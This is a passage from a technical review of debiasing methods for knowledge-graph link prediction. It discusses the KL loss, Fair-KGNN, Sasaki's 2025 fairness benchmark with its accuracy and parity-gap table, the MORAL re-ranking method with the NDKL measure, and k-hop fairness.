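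But the test left out the facts that such a model can no longer predict. Fisher and colleagues removed all questions about a person's gender, religion, ethnicity or nationality, roughly 2% of the total. They consider the loss small, since these facts are often on record and predicting them when they aren't is likely to be controversial. For a profiling machine, however, the loss is large, because predicting religion and gender is part of its purpose. Given an army general in London, a corrected model would make no prediction about the general's gender.

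The signals carry useful information for predicting the approved relations. When Fisher and colleagues added the attribute vectors to a model trained with the KL loss, the MRR on a typical approved relation rose by about 25% on FB15K, 6% on FB3M and 12% on Wikidata. The model had evidently become worse at predicting people's languages when it couldn't use nationality.

So the warning is right about profiling and some facets, but the overall accuracy of link prediction hardly depends on these signals. None of these studies tested the claim as Ilievski and colleagues made it, which would require comparing how software that interprets text performs with ordinary and corrected embeddings. In their own experiment with people who share a name, profiles helped so little that removing gender from them could not have hurt performance much.

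### Acting on the link between gender and occupation

Chuang, Lai and colleagues (2022) object in *Mitigating Relational Bias on Knowledge Graphs* that making a person's gender hard to recover does not necessarily weaken the association between "engineer" and "male". These two entities are two steps apart in the graph, connected through people. If five of eight engineers in the data are men, a graph neural network that passes information along these paths will place "engineer" closer to "male".

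Their method, Fair-KGNN, acts on the two-step path itself. For each occupation, it multiplies four vectors number by number:

Φ(male) = occupation value × occupation relation × gender relation × male

It does the same for "female", and training then shrinks Φ(male) − Φ(female). If we add up the numbers in that difference and multiply by α, we get Fisher and colleagues' nudge score for DistMult. Fair-KGNN thus reduces a direct measure of the occupational stereotype, whereas the KL loss reduces the model's ability to recognise gender.

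The difference would also vanish if "male" and "female" became the same vector, but the model could then no longer represent which of the two a person is. Chuang and colleagues therefore add a second term that keeps the two vectors apart. They tested the method on three knowledge graphs, for the links between gender and occupation and between nationality and salary, and report that it reduced bias while preserving accuracy. The training target is closely related to the nudge score, so a fall in that score alone would be weak evidence of reduced bias. Comparing the occupations predicted for women and men would be more convincing.

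### The 2025 benchmark

Sasaki compared ordinary training of graph neural networks with seven fairness methods on nine graphs. Three of the graphs consisted of people from YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, linked to their relatives and described by other facts about them. On YAGO and DBpedia, the task was to distinguish people in politics, government and education from people in the arts, and the sensitive attribute was Western or non-Western nationality. On Wikidata, the task was to distinguish politicians from everyone else, and the sensitive attribute was gender.

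On all three knowledge graphs, more accurate settings tended to treat the two groups less equally. The parity gap is the difference between the two groups in how often a model gives them a particular label. Its correlation with AUC, a measure of accuracy, was 0.68 for YAGO, 0.70 for DBpedia and 0.87 for Wikidata. On the other six graphs, the correlation ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. Sasaki concludes that knowledge graphs make it harder to be both accurate and fair.

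Part of this follows from the definition of parity. The table shows results for one standard kind of network, in per cent and percentage points. The last two rows come from the counts of people in each group:

| | YAGO, accuracy | YAGO, parity gap | Wikidata, accuracy | Wikidata, parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9 | 24.4 | 67.1 | 2.0 |
| FairDrop | 61.6 | 12.5 | 66.7 | 2.0 |
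| Undersampling | 69.5 | 23.6 | 72.2 | 19.5 |
| FairGNN | 66.5 | 18.8 | 66.5 | 0.2 |
| FairSIN | 71.1 | 22.1 | 73.0 | 21.1 |
| Always the commoner answer | 52 | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| Always the right answer | 100 | 2 | 100 | 56 |

Politicians are so much more common among the men than among the women in the Wikidata graph that an error-free model would have a gap of 56 points. The models with tiny gaps are no more accurate than a program that calls everybody a politician. FairSIN and undersampling, which discards some records from over-represented groups, made the gap much wider, but the models trained with them learned something about who is a politician.

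In YAGO, by contrast, the two nationality groups contain almost equal shares of people in politics and education, 49% and 47%, yet ordinary training produced a gap of 24 points. The model greatly exaggerated a small difference, so base rates don't justify the gap. FairDrop, which removes links before training if they contribute to biased predictions, halved the gap but lowered accuracy by eight points.

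Sasaki finds that methods that change the data, such as FairDrop and undersampling, often improve fairness, whereas methods that change the training improve accuracy more often. The table shows uneven results, since undersampling barely helped on YAGO and widened the gap on Wikidata. The case for FairDrop is stronger. Among the settings that no other setting could match on every measure at once, FairDrop supplied the most on all three knowledge graphs. But a model that gave everyone the same label could also make that list, because its gap would be zero, the smallest possible. On DBpedia, always giving the more common answer would be right 61% of the time, and no method in the standard setting was that accurate.

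The choice of when to stop training mattered about as much as the choice of method. On the knowledge graphs, each explained just under half of the variation in the parity gap. If a developer compares two methods under a single stopping rule, the difference between them may therefore be due to the rule.

### Correcting the order of a list

A link prediction model produces a ranked list, and users mostly look at the top. Mattos, Lina and Silva argue in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025) that demographic parity is the wrong standard for such lists because it ignores order. Suppose software suggests ten people as possible bankers, five men and five women. A list that alternates between the sexes and one that puts all the men first would score the same on parity.

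They use a measure called NDKL, which checks the mixture at every depth of the list:

NDKL = (1/Z) Σ D(mixture in the top k, target mixture) / log₂(k + 1)

D is the same divergence as in the KL loss. The logarithm gives the top places more weight, and Z rescales the weights so they add up to 1. With a target of half men and half women, the list with all the men first scores 0.48 and the alternating list scores 0.16. The alternating list does not reach zero because the first place alone cannot be split evenly between men and women.

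Their second objection concerns links between people, such as suggested friendships. Researchers usually compare links within groups with links between groups. This puts links between men and links between women in the same category, so suggestions can look fair even if nearly all the links within groups are between men.

Mattos and colleagues propose a correction called MORAL, which trains a separate model for each of the three kinds of pair and merges their suggestions into one list. At each position, it adds the best remaining suggestion from whichever kind brings the mixture closest to the target. On a network of basketball players, 80% of its top 1,000 suggestions were right, with an NDKL of 0.02. The most accurate competing method got 86% right, with an NDKL of 0.20. On the other five networks, MORAL was within four points of the most accurate method and had the lowest NDKL.

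MORAL's target is the mixture that already exists in the network. If women have few links to one another, MORAL will keep suggesting few. Calling this fair assumes that the present network is a good model for the future one, an assumption Kraft and Usbeck reject in their example of US presidents.

All six networks describe people, including Facebook users and bank customers, but none comes from a knowledge base. Re-ordering would be easy to apply to a question such as "Who is a footballer?". With a target of 50% women, it could have corrected TransE's list of 91 women and 8 men without retraining. It would be less useful for questions about one person's occupation, because the candidates are occupations and have no gender.

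### Beyond direct neighbours

Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026), in *k-hop Fairness*, add that fairness can depend on distance in the graph. For example, a network might have one mixed cluster and one cluster of women who know only each other. A system designed to add links between the sexes will find the most likely ones in the mixed cluster, where people already have such contacts. This improves parity but doesn't help the isolated women.

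Their measure therefore treats each distance k separately. For each person, it averages the predicted chance of a link to members of a given group exactly k steps away. It then averages these values over the people in each group and compares the groups. Everyone counts equally, so a few well-connected people can't dominate the result.

One way to reduce the bias is to change the graph. On a network of political blogs, adding links to reduce the bias for pairs two steps apart also reduced it at one step but increased it at three. Correcting the predictions afterwards avoids this problem because it alters only the scores of pairs at the chosen distance. At one step, the correction did not reduce accuracy, but only because it changed the scores of links the model had seen in training, which the test excluded. At two steps, accuracy could fall substantially, because many of the links in the test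 connect people who share a neighbour. At greater distances, accuracy fell only slightly.

None of the five graphs contains knowledge-base facts. Two describe links between users of Facebook and the Slovak social network Pokec, and the others contain political blogs, academic co-authorship and artificial data. The method would also need adapting, because it treats all links as the same kind, while a knowledge base distinguishes a person's occupation from their birthplace. Size is another obstacle, because the software has to consider every pair, and the nine million people that Radstok and colleagues counted in Wikidata would require about 80 trillion entries.
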